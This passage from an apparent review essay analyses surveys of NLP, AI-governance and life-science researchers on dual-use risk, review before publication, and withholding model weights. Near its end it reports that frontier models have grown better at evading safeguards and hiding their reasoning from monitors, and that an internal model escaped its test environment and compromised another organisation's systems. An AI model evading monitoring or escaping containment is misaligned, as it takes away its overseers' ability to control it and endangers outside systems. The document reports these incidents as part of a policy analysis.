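Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that it is unethical to "build and publicly release" a system that people can easily put to harmful use. The paper labels this item "It is unethical to build easily-misusable systems", which leaves out the words about release, but respondents saw only the full statement. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) repeat the label in *Thorny Roses*, where they cite the result as a sign that professionals are responsible for minimising misuse.

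The missing words matter because the statement covers both building and publishing such a system. Anyone who thinks it wrong to build one in private should also agree with the statement, so 59 percent is roughly the largest share that could object to building alone. The real share may be much lower, because a researcher willing to build the system and keep it in the lab could also agree. Michael and colleagues call the wording "admittedly vague" and say they wanted to learn whether researchers feel responsible for what others do with their systems. The item is reasonable evidence on that broader question.

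This result is not directly comparable with the 60 percent who supported pre-publication review in 2019, because the metasurvey's percentages leave out people who called a question ill-posed, said they knew too little or preferred not to answer. Counted the same way, support for review in 2019 was 64 percent. On each metasurvey question, fewer than 20 percent of respondents gave one of those answers, so between 47 and 59 percent of all respondents agreed with the statement about misusable systems.

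The scale had no neutral option, and the instructions told people to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" even if they had only a slight preference, for instance if their answer was "it depends". In the published version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) warn that their totals therefore probably include many people who do not hold the opinion strongly. They also acknowledge that strongly worded statements can influence the answers.

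Respondents to the metasurvey also predicted how many people in the target group would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. The team averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. For the statement about easily misused systems, the average prediction was 57 percent, 2 points too low. Predictions on other subjects were much less accurate. Respondents expected 47 percent to believe that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did.

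The accurate prediction is weaker evidence than it seems that respondents knew their colleagues' views. For five of the eight statements about ethics, the average prediction fell between 47 and 59 percent, while actual agreement ranged from 25 to 74 percent. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and actual agreement with this statement happened to be there. Still, respondents did not generally think their colleagues were indifferent to misuse, so if researchers take few precautions, a mistaken belief that nobody else cares is probably not the main reason.

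Seventy-four percent of women agreed with the statement, compared with 53 percent of men. People who believed that very general AI deserves the field's attention and that recent work is leading towards it also tended to agree with the statement, though this cluster of opinions accounts for only 5.5 percent of the variation in the data. Similarly, in the 2019 survey, people with more interest in AI safety were somewhat more likely to support review.

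At least some of the respondents who considered it unethical to release easily misused systems did not support government regulation, since only 41 percent of all respondents agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of language technology. Most respondents (74 percent) also agreed that ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with the progress of science.

### What counts as dual use

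The other two surveys asked more directly about misuse, which they called "dual use." The term traditionally refers to goods and technology with both civilian and military applications. Language technology researchers have broadened it in different ways, which affects what their surveys measure.

Kaffee and colleagues ran their survey from April through June 2022, overlapping with the metasurvey. They invited anyone in the field through Twitter, professional mailing lists and Reddit. Of 256 participants, 48 completed the questionnaire, and the team discarded the incomplete responses. The questionnaire defined dual use as any task that someone can intentionally use for a "harmful (secondary) purpose" besides its main application. Only 56 percent considered this definition appropriate, and most found it too vague. They wanted to know, for instance, what counted as a task or as harmful.

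After the survey, the team narrowed the definition to the malicious reuse of research products developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended harm, such as a translation system reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes systems whose main purpose the team considers harmful, such as software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (Van Miltenburg, 2025) defines dual use much more broadly, as any unintended consequence of research that harms people's lives. Its survey followed a request from the ACL's board, which asked all the ACL's special interest groups about dual use in their areas. Van Miltenburg chaired SIGGEN, the group for research on programs that produce text, at the time. The survey went out in October 2024 to a mailing list of between 400 and 500 people, and 23 replied. It simply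 asked about the "potential negative effects" of the technology.

| Survey | What respondents considered | Does someone have to intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| NLP Community Metasurvey | Systems that people can easily use in harmful ways | No |
| Kaffee and colleagues | Tasks that someone can intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose | Yes |
| Van Miltenburg | Negative effects of text-generation technology | No |

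A criminal who uses a text generator to write phishing emails fits all three descriptions. But SIGGEN members also listed writers losing their livelihoods, the energy that large models consume, and texts becoming more alike because a few models produce them. Withholding a trained model may keep it from the criminal, but it does little about most of the other problems, some of which arise when people use the technology as its makers intended. Someone can therefore worry a great deal about dual use in van Miltenburg's sense and still see little point in withholding anything.

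### Declining to build

In the metasurvey, 48 percent of respondents agreed that it is "inherently unethical" to develop systems for predicting people's internal psychological characteristics, such as emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation. Respondents were almost evenly split on this item, which concerned building such systems and did not mention releasing them.

However, a respondent could object to the intended use of such a system rather than its misuse, for example because guessing someone's sexual orientation invades their privacy even if nobody abuses the result. Many respondents complained about the item. Some objected to grouping passing emotions with lasting traits, and others said their answer depended on what information the system would have about a person. Michael and colleagues could not tell how much of the split came from these different readings.

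Kaffee and colleagues asked an open question about what respondents do to limit the misuse of their research. The most common precaution, described by 22.7 percent, was choosing tasks that they thought less open to harmful use. One respondent preferred "niche tasks" in the hope that nobody could generalise them into something harmful. The category also covers people who turn down jobs or projects because they are uncomfortable with how others would use their models. Fewer respondents mentioned limiting access to their data and code, which is a form of withholding.

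These answers show that some researchers exercise restraint at the start of a project, which a survey about publication would not detect. It is unclear whether this restraint works, because respondents did not explain how they recognised a safe task, and a method that looks too specialised to misuse may have wider applications.

The SIGGEN survey came closest to asking whether researchers should leave some subjects alone. It asked if any topics that would otherwise seem suitable for the field were ethically or legally out of bounds. Seven of the 23 respondents said yes. Their examples included:

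- imitating the style of authors whose work is under copyright
- encouraging people to form one-sided emotional attachments to AI companions
- impersonating people in other ways
- writing persuasive text in order to manipulate readers
- generating malicious content
- military applications

The question combined ethics with law, so a respondent who named copyright may have had only a legal obstacle in mind. Van Miltenburg adds that there can be good reasons to study each of these topics. A team might generate manipulative text to train a program that detects it, much as the Grover team did with fake news. Even a respondent who thinks manipulation should be off limits might make an exception for that work.

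### Concern and precautions

Of the 48 people who completed the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 37 (77 percent) said the potential misuse of their research was "somewhat important" or "very important" to them. Only 22 (46 percent) said they thought about it often or always, so at least 15 considered it important but thought about it only sometimes or less. They may take the risk seriously but have little reason to think about it often.

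Kaffee and colleagues sorted the answers about precautions and found that the largest group, 31.8 percent, took no steps to prevent misuse, while 22.7 percent chose safer tasks. These percentages correspond to 14 and 10 out of 44, so the team apparently did not count all 48 respondents. Other answers included writing ethics statements, removing personal details from datasets and rejecting certain sources of funding. Researchers who write an ethics statement inform readers of a danger but do not make the work harder to misuse, so they can count as taking precautions and still release everything.

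The questionnaire also asked at which stages of a research project respondents considered misuse. They did so mostly while developing ideas and writing the paper, and less after submitting it. This matters for withholding because authors often publish their code, data and models after submission. The 2019 respondents were least insistent about sharing these materials, which can be the most useful to a malicious reader. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once a system exists, which is another reason to reconsider misuse after submission. However, authors decide what the paper itself will reveal while writing it, when respondents gave misuse more attention.

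The answers about stages are hard to interpret. According to the paper, 58.3 percent of respondents indicated that none of the listed stages fitted, yet they also selected stages. The option reads "At none of these stages", which could also mean that a respondent never thinks about misuse. The broad contrast between early and late stages may be right, but the data are too unclear to support finer distinctions.

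A lack of support may partly explain the gap between respondents' concern and their actions. Only 37.5 percent felt that their institution supported them in preventing misuse. Many had access to an ethics board, but such boards usually examine how a study treats its participants and seldom consider how other people might later use the results.

Published papers show a similar pattern. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) reviews research spanning language technology and computer security. It finds that misuse was the potential harm mentioned most often, in 37 percent of papers, but that most papers treated it as an afterthought or ignored it. Because a review of papers does not depend on who answers a questionnaire, it is a useful check on Kaffee and colleagues' result. However, attackers are an obvious concern in this field, and papers on other subjects may well discuss misuse less.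 The review would also miss researchers who dropped a risky idea or withheld a model without saying so.

### Review, openness and objections

Some SIGGEN members wanted researchers to submit their proposals to ethics boards. This is stricter than the review in the 2019 survey, which required only that a paper's authors discuss publishing it. A board that examines a proposal can stop a project before anyone builds the system. Respondents also noted that researchers in industry may have no board to consult.

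Another suggestion was to "open source as much as possible" so that others could examine the work critically, which makes openness itself a precaution. This is compatible with the ethics board proposal, since a board could approve a project on condition that the researchers publish everything. Van Miltenburg's summary of the suggestions also includes labels on machine-written text, safeguards that make models refuse certain requests, and compulsory sections on a paper's limitations. It contains no proposal to withhold code, data or models. But the question asked for best practices that respondents already knew of, so this absence may only mean that withholding was not an established practice in their field.

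Two respondents rejected the survey's premise. One did not think the potential for malicious use was specific to text generation. The other called the question "ridiculous" and compared it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Their objection has some force against van Miltenburg's definition, which is so broad that it would apply to almost any invention. It is weaker against the metasurvey's question, which was about systems that people can *easily* use in harmful ways. Respondents could therefore treat a hammer differently from a more dangerous tool.

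### How far to trust volunteers

People chose whether to take part in each of these surveys, but how much this biases the results depends on the survey's subject. The metasurvey covered some thirty controversies, from the scientific value of the field's papers to whether language models understand language, so a strong opinion about misuse was only one of many reasons to answer it. Its sample did overrepresent Twitter users and people in the United States. It also included only 5 percent of the target group, and if agreement among the rest were 10 points lower than in the sample, there would be no majority. The 59 percent agreement is a rough indication that opinion was divided, probably with more people agreeing than not.

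Kaffee and colleagues' questionnaire had "Dual Use" in its title, and they expect that people interested in the subject were more likely to finish it. (They also heard from at least one opponent, who wrote "Please don't ruin science.") With 48 respondents, the margin of error on the 77 percent is already 12 points, and the 208 people who did not finish are a bigger problem. Let $q$ be the share of them who considered misuse important. Among all 256 participants, the majority disappears when

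$$\frac{37 + 208q}{256} < 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 0.44$$

Not all of those people left for lack of interest. The questionnaire asked unpaid volunteers to list the tasks they worked on and then describe harmful uses of each one, which required a lot of typing. But people who cared about misuse had more reason to finish, so 77 percent is probably too high for the field as a whole.

The same bias makes the finding about precautions more believable. About three in ten respondents did nothing to prevent misuse, even though they cared enough to finish a survey on it, so the share in the wider field is unlikely to be much smaller and may well be larger. Some of those who took no precautions may have had good reason, because the risk varies widely with the type of work. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave text generation tasks an average vulnerability rating of 3.8, compared with 2.7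 for tasks in searching and mining text, though a few of the survey's averages are based on as few as three answers.

In the SIGGEN survey, 7 out of 23 respondents considered some topics out of bounds. Even if the respondents were a random sample, that share would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Van Miltenburg presents the survey as a collection of concerns and ideas for later discussion, and gives no counts for most answers. The survey can show that some researchers who build text generators favor ethics review, some favor maximum openness and some reject the question outright, but not which of these views is most common.

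## Support for restricting the release of powerful models

A researcher who doesn't object to building a powerful model may still think its makers should limit who can use or copy it. Most evidence about this view comes from people who work at or study the largest AI companies. In 2023 most members of a hand-picked panel favoured limits, and by late 2026 some company staff doubted that the strongest models could ever be released safely. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of researchers about releasing model weights.

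### How a model differs from a finding

Authors can leave details out of a paper, but they cannot let readers use a finding without telling them what it is. A company, however, can let people use a model without publishing its weights. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected partners, or let the public use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's programs send requests to the model while the weights stay on the company's computers. Publishing the weights is the most open option.

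While a company hosts a model, it can monitor how people use it, cut off abusive users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on without the developer knowing. Nobody can take back a published finding either, but a company can offer access to a model and later withdraw it.

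Authors often publish papers without releasing the model weights. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) reviews 146 papers on models that work with computer code. Code was released with 65 of them and data with 57, but weights with only 15, perhaps because earlier models were simple enough that readers didn't need them. A team that withholds a dangerous model therefore does not break a strong custom. Authors surveyed in 2019 also gave trained models the lowest rating for sharing.

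Weights matter more now because few readers could rebuild a leading model from a paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Withholding weights is therefore a bigger obstacle to misuse than it was with GPT-2, but it also hinders other researchers more. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), some research on models' inner workings and safety requires direct access to the weights, which an API does not provide. Outsiders can also use weights to check a developer's claims, although they would also need the data and training code to reproduce the whole project.

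*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight models can catch up with closed ones within a few months, so keeping one company's weights private may not keep similar capabilities private for long. The report recommends deciding how widely to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting.

### The 2023 expert survey

Schuett and colleagues asked about several of these choices in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, they invited 92 experts and received 51 responses. They chose sectors, then organisations in each sector, then experts at each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and jobs, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Respondents could name more than one sector; 25 said they worked at AI companies,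 13 in academia and 13 in civil society.

The questionnaire contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The team defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were companies that aim to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

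Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with the statement "Before publishing research, AGI labs should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms." Of those, 38 strongly agreed, while the one remaining respondent strongly disagreed.

The statement on open release was that AGI labs "should not open-source powerful models" unless they "can demonstrate that it is ...". Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, often with the code. Forty-three respondents (84 percent) agreed, 29 of them strongly, and seven (14 percent) disagreed. The table compares these answers with those on related practices.

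| What the labs should do | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review research for potential harms before publishing it | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Put safety restrictions on powerful models after deployment | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 47 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 43 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 43 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
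| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 39 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The 84 percent agreement was typical of the survey, in which agreement averaged 85 percent across all 50 statements. Disagreement was more unusual, at about three times the average of 4.6 percent. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their statements about ways of releasing models were too general, since the best choice depends on the circumstances, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

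The exception in the open-sourcing statement made it easier to accept. The questionnaire did not define "powerful" or "sufficient", so respondents could agree whether they thought most models would easily pass the test or none would. The team originally labelled the item "No open-sourcing" but later changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misunderstandings.

The statement placed the burden of proof on the lab, whereas many supporters of open models would put it on those who want restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against assuming that closed systems are safer. A researcher could share the panel's concern about dangerous models and still disagree with the statement about who should bear the burden of proof.

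Support was much lower for a stricter limit. Only 21 of the 37 people who answered that item agreed that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. So even in this panel, many people who wanted labs to be careful about releasing powerful models did not support stopping them from releasing a major advance.

### Why the panel cannot stand for conference authors

Schuett and colleagues looked for experts with a record in AGI safety and governance rather than sampling machine learning researchers, and they acknowledge that their list probably favoured people they already knew. The 51 respondents may represent the 92 invited experts fairly well, since the response rate was 55 percent, but many NeurIPS and ICML authors have never worked on safety or governance. The 33 respondents who let the team publish their names include the philosopher Toby Ord, the legal scholar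 Noah Feldman and the writer Brian Christian, as well as several researchers from Google DeepMind.

Choosing people for their interest in safety also tends to raise support for precautions. The 2019 survey's regression, which linked interest in safety to support for pre-publication review, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Respondents in the regression averaged 0.40 on the scale from −2 to 2. Moving from the average priority rating to the highest adds about 0.25, and moving up the entire familiarity scale adds about 0.60:

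$$0.40 + 0.25 + 0.60 = 1.25$$

The 2023 panel averaged 1.69 on its own review statement, so even a generous adjustment for interest in safety does not explain the whole difference. The questions also differed, because the 2019 respondents judged a practice for all research institutions and had to consider the time it would take, while the panel judged one for a few wealthy companies and read nothing about the time or money required. The panel's near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence of what conference authors thought in 2023, and weaker evidence of what they think now.

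### What researchers expect companies to do

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team had invited 182 people, found through papers on AI that improves itself, conference workshops, personal contacts and participants' recommendations. Like the 2023 panel, the participants had usually thought about the subject more than most researchers.

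The interviewer asked participants whether companies that had developed AI systems able to greatly speed up AI research would release them or keep them internal. Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version and keeping the full model internal.

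The paper's abstract reports that 17 of all 25 participants expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, but the ten and the six in the detailed results add up to only 16. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help sort participants' positions into categories, and another reader might classify some of them differently. The detailed count is safer to use, and Field's later account, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), also gives half of the 20.

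Participants gave mostly commercial reasons for expecting secrecy. In 12 interviews, they said that releasing such a model would help competitors, and in 10 they said that companies would rather use their limited computing power for their own research than for serving customers. Participants raised concerns about the technology spreading in only six interviews, and some of those concerns were about rivals copying the model rather than anyone using it to cause harm. Keeping a model private for commercial reasons is different from withholding it because it is dangerous, even if the public sees no difference.

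Among participants who expected release, the most commonly cited reason was companies' need for revenue and investment. In seven interviews, participants suggested that governments might prevent companies from keeping such systems to themselves. Field notes that, since the interviews, the US government has instead temporarily suspended access to one powerful model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

These answers are predictions, which participants did not necessarily like. Those who expected companies to keep models internal were more likely to worry about a lack of oversight. One called internal-only use "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information. In six interviews, participants worried that whoever first automated AI research could gain lasting power over everyone else. Someone with that worry could think that keeping a model from the public increases the risk.

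In these interviews, "public release" included products that customers use through an API, so participants who expected public release did not necessarily expect companies to publish any weights.

### The remedies they favoured

The interviews asked participants directly what they thought should be done. Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Some objected that a threshold precise enough to enforce may not match the danger it is meant to prevent. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit set too early would block useful work.

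Greater transparency had wider support. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured it, while in the results section five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. These figures are compatible because a participant could want both transparency and thresholds. The most common proposals were to require companies to report their progress in automating AI research, reveal more about the models they use internally, and keep humans meaningfully in charge. In his later account, Field writes that all participants agreed on two priorities: better information for the government and the public, and more government capacity to forecast AI progress and build safeguards.

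A company could tell regulators what an internal system can do and how staff use it without giving anyone outside the company access to it. The support participants expressed for transparency is therefore compatible with strict limits on release, although the interviewer did not ask whether they approved of such limits.

### Company staff in November 2026

A year after the interviews, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. She cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, people inside and outside the companies have discussed whether to stop releasing the most advanced models to the public, and whether to train new ones at all.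 Some insiders think researchers can solve the safety problems, while others doubt it and want the companies to stop training.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but Mills's sources worry mainly that nobody can reliably control the models, which have become better at getting around safeguards and at hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Keeping the weights private does little to solve this problem while the company still uses the model. Field reports that in July 2026 an internal OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised another organisation's systems. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

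The story has more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to rest on one or two disgruntled employees. It is good evidence that both companies are having this debate, and it identifies some of the positions people take, but it cannot show how common each position is. Mills gives no number or share of employees for "many", and a reporter could probably find two dozen sources whether 5% of the staff held this view or most of them did. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a journalist than colleagues who think existing safeguards are adequate. Some sources may be familiar with the debate without opposing release, so the number of sources is not a count of opponents.

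Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter by August 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The count gives a minimum number of supporters for that request. But the letter concerns how fast companies develop AI, and someone could sign it and still want every finished model to be public.

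### The missing survey question

Company statements are a poor substitute for a survey of researchers, because a company's position reflects its business as well as its assessment of the risks, and its researchers may disagree with it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that chip makers such as Nvidia benefit from every additional model that creates demand for their products. It describes Anthropic as the industry's clearest public sceptic of releasing the weights of the most advanced models, but Willison reports that even Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

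The largest recent survey of AI researchers does not settle whether they support restricting the release of powerful models. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The main findings listed in the project's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), include researchers' views on training data, regulation-related responsibilities and public involvement, but nothing on releasing model weights.

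The survey asked researchers what worried them most about AI. The most common answer, at 10.6 percent, was malicious use, which is a reason to keep powerful models' weights private. Another 3.9 percent named the concentration of power in a few companies, which is a reason to publish the weights.

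## Whether support for review means support for withholding

No survey appears to have asked a broad sample of machine learning researchers whether authors should withhold hazardous results. Most respondents to the 2019 survey supported pre-publication review, but this suggests only that most probably did not think it always wrong to leave something out of a publication. Life scientists have answered more direct questions. In a 2007 survey, 87 percent wanted lead scientists to assess their own research for possible misuse, but only 21 percent wanted restrictions on publishing it.

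### The argument and its missing premise

The argument from review to withholding starts from two premises:

1. Most respondents in 2019, about 60 percent, agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review.
2. As Zhang and colleagues defined it, review can end in a decision not to publish parts of the research.

People often support a procedure without supporting every outcome it can have. A voter, for example, can want an election and still hope that one of the candidates loses. Respondents' support for review therefore doesn't by itself show that most of them support withholding parts of some research.

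A more modest premise, and one easier to defend, is that people who support a procedure presumably accept that an outcome named in its definition is sometimes the right one. Zhang and colleagues' definition of review required that the discussion could affect a real decision, such as not publishing parts of the research. Someone who believed that authors must always publish everything therefore had an obvious reason to disagree with the proposal. This is the best argument for the inference, and it makes it likely that most supporters of review would accept withholding in at least some imaginable case.

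Even a firm believer in openness could have supported the proposed review, because it added only a discussion. Authors can already leave things out of their papers without asking anyone, and the review gave nobody else a veto. One respondent might have expected the discussion to end in full publication nearly every time, perhaps with an extra paragraph about risks. Another might have trusted co-authors to decide but objected to a conference, an employer or a government doing so. Both could sincerely support review and oppose almost any policy of withholding.

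Support for withholding could be higher than 60 percent as well as lower. A researcher who thinks authors are poor judges of their own work may have rejected a one-hour meeting among co-authors as pointless but still want an outside body to keep dangerous results out of print.

### A survey that asked about restrictions

The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) describes the survey of life scientists, which the council ran with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The survey was about bioterrorism, and its questionnaire defined dual use research as work that is intended only for beneficial purposes but that someone could misapply.

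The AAAS had 64,787 life scientists among its members and working email addresses for 24,194 of them. From August to October 2007 it contacted 10,000 of these, and 1,570 (16 percent) completed the questionnaire, almost the same response rate as in the 2019 survey. Another 384 answered part of it. *Approach*, the methods chapter of the National Research Council's report, explains that the AAAS separated names from answers to protect members' anonymity. Nobody could then compare respondents with nonrespondents, and the committee behind the report declined to generalise beyond those who answered.

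The respondents may have been unusual. A quarter said they had worked with "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates, while the committee estimated that fewer than 10 percent of the country's life scientists could legally be working with them at the time. Part of the gap has other explanations, since the question covered past work and some respondents may not have known which substances were on the list.

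The table shows support for some of the measures in the questionnaire.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Initial assessment of dual use potential by the project's lead scientist | 87% |
| Codes of conduct from professional societies | 82% |
| Formal assurance to the institution that scientists are assessing their work | 67% |
| Statement in grant applications that the applicants have considered dual use | 60% |
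| Journal policies on publishing dual use research | 57% |
| Greater restrictions on access to specific agents or toxins | 47% |
| Review of grant proposals by the institution before submission | 41% |
| Greater federal oversight | 26% |
| Alteration or removal of certain methods or findings before publication | 22% |
| Restrictions on disclosing details in personal communication | 21% |
| Restrictions on publishing findings | 21% |

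The same number of people, 1,658, answered the items on initial assessment and on publication restrictions, so the results limit how many people could have supported both. Since 87 percent supported assessment and 21 percent supported restrictions, at least 66 percent of respondents (87 minus 21) supported assessment without agreeing to restrictions. At most 24 percent of those who supported assessment (21 out of 87) also supported restrictions.

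This gap is probably more reliable than either figure alone. If people worried about bioterrorism were more likely to reply, they would have raised support for both measures, and much of the bias would cancel out.

More than half of respondents disagreed with each of the three limits on communicating research, even though the scale had a neutral option. The item on altering papers was mild, since it mentioned only "certain" methods or findings. Anyone who thought that even one method should not be published could have agreed with it, although some respondents may have read it as a proposal for routine censorship.

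Many respondents who thought publications could be dangerous still did not support restricting them. According to *Results of the Survey*, the findings chapter of the National Academies' report, 40 percent believed that journal articles contain enough information for someone with college-level training in the life sciences to create a harmful biological agent. That is nearly twice the share who wanted to restrict publication, so at least close to half of the people who held this belief did not support restrictions. Across all respondents who gave a definite answer about journals, the correlation between the two views was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some respondents argued in their comments that restrictions would also hold back the research needed to respond to an outbreak, which could lead a scientist to oppose restrictions even while taking the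 danger seriously.

### Who would make the decision

Support fell as the decision moved away from the scientist, from 87 percent for assessment by the lead scientist to 41 percent for institutional review of grant proposals and 26 percent for more federal oversight. The items also differ in other ways. For example, reviewing a proposal can delay a project before it starts. But the pattern would fit with many scientists accepting review only if they remain in charge of it.

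Support for assessment by the lead scientist barely predicted support for federal oversight, with a correlation of 0.03. Support for institutional review of grant proposals predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.38. The first correlation is low partly because nearly everyone favoured self-assessment, so that view did little to distinguish scientists from one another.

The items on restricting publication did not specify who would impose the restrictions. They appeared among policy steps to protect national security, next to licences for laboratory equipment and certification for researchers, so many respondents probably imagined a government rule. Some who disagreed may therefore have objected to regulators rather than to withholding itself. A scientist who would willingly cut a dangerous method from a paper could still have disagreed with all three items.

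The 2019 question avoided this problem only because it left the decision to the authors, so its result is least informative about cases where authors want to publish and someone else wants to stop them.

### How rarely review blocks a publication

People can easily support a procedure that they expect to have almost no consequences, and the life scientists had good reason to expect that. By about the time of the survey, the 11 journals of the American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual use concerns. The National Academies report that authors made minor changes to four manuscripts and that two others were not published, so the screening affected about one manuscript in 2,700.

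The two papers went unpublished because their authors were unwilling to provide full details of their methods. The society held that a paper without its methods undermines science, since nobody can repeat the work. Review could therefore end with no paper being published, but authors could not publish their findings while withholding the dangerous details.

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* finds a similar shortage of cases across US biology. Funding for defence against biological weapons grew enormously after 2001, and much of it paid for the kind of work likely to raise concern, yet the same few experiments are still cited as examples. The paper also notes that proposals for oversight set out steps for assessing research without explaining how to weigh future benefits against future harms. Agreement on a review process can hide disagreement about that weighing. Two scientists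 may both want a discussion before publication, even though one would withhold a result with a small chance of misuse and the other would withhold almost nothing.

A later dispute gave scientists a clearer idea of what blocking a paper would involve. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) describe the two cases on which the US government's biosecurity advisory board had ruled. In 2005, the board quickly supported publishing the synthesis of the 1918 flu virus. In the 2011 case, on experiments with the H5N1 bird flu virus, it first asked for a halt to publication and the removal of details about the methods, then reversed its decision six months later after a heated argument among scientists and security experts. The dispute cannot show which side had more support, but it arose over an attempt to withhold results, whereas the 2005 review, which ended in publication, caused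 little public debate.

Support for journal policies also seems to have been rather abstract. In 2007, 57 percent of life scientists wanted such policies, but more than two thirds did not know whether the journals in their field already had one. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on dual use research, reports a survey of 400 randomly selected life science journals by David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, only 12 (7.7 percent) had a written policy. One editor had handled dual use manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use".

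### Limits of the comparison with machine learning

The life scientists' answers show that a large majority can support review while a large majority also opposes restricting publication. Their percentages cannot be applied to machine learning researchers.

The 2019 definition of review included withholding as a possible outcome, unlike the life scientists' item on initial assessment. Respondents in 2019 were therefore agreeing to something closer to withholding, so the gap between their support for review and for restrictions is likely narrower than 66 points.

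Publishing customs also differ between biology and machine learning. Biologists consider a paper incomplete without its methods, but machine learning researchers often publish without code or weights, so they could keep a dangerous model private and still publish a normal paper.

A trained model also has no close equivalent in the 2007 survey. It is as easy to copy as an article, but like a microbe, it can be used to do harm by someone who doesn't understand how it was made. Life scientists were more than twice as willing to restrict access to specific agents and toxins as to restrict publication. If machine learning researchers think of weights as dangerous material rather than knowledge, many more than 21 percent of them might support withholding weights. The 2019 respondents were less insistent on sharing models, which is consistent with this, though they may have had other reasons.

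Other differences suggest that machine learning researchers might be even less willing to restrict publication. The life scientists were thinking about bioterrorism, which could kill large numbers of people, and most still opposed restrictions. In 2019 few machine learning results could plausibly have done harm on that scale. The 2019 definition also covered ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy, and withholding a paper is seldom the obvious remedy for those.

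US biologists who worked with select agents already had to register and obtain security clearance, so they may have taken "restrictions" to mean more of a burden they already knew. Machine learning researchers had no comparable system in 2019, and it is hard to guess whether that made them more relaxed about restrictions or more suspicious of them.

### What life scientists did about their own work

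The 2007 questionnaire also asked whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research because someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 people who answered, 260 (15 percent) had made at least one change. The most common changes came well before publication:

- 9 percent limited their conversations about their research
- 4 percent decided against working with particular people
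- 4 percent decided against a specific project or experiment
- 2 percent modified a manuscript
- 1 percent decided against submitting a manuscript

Most of the committee had expected fewer changes. In an informal poll at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in March 2008, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten US life scientists had taken any such action. Voluntary restraint is easy to miss because the experiments scientists drop and the details they leave out of conversations never reach a journal.

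Some of these changes were not judgements about a hazardous result. A few comments disturbed the committee because they expressed suspicion of foreign scientists. Avoiding a colleague because of their nationality is different from withholding a finding because of what it could enable.

Respondents who considered their own research dual use were much more likely to have made a change (38 percent, against 11 percent of the others), but they were no more supportive of publication restrictions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated restrictions 2.3 on average, compared with 2.5 among the others. The difference is small, but if personal restraint went with support for restrictions, their average should have been clearly higher.

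A scientist may hold back a risky detail and still oppose any policy requiring others to do the same. The 2019 question was only about institutions, so it could not distinguish machine learning researchers' own willingness to withhold from their support for requiring it of others.

### How NeurIPS authors treated impact statements

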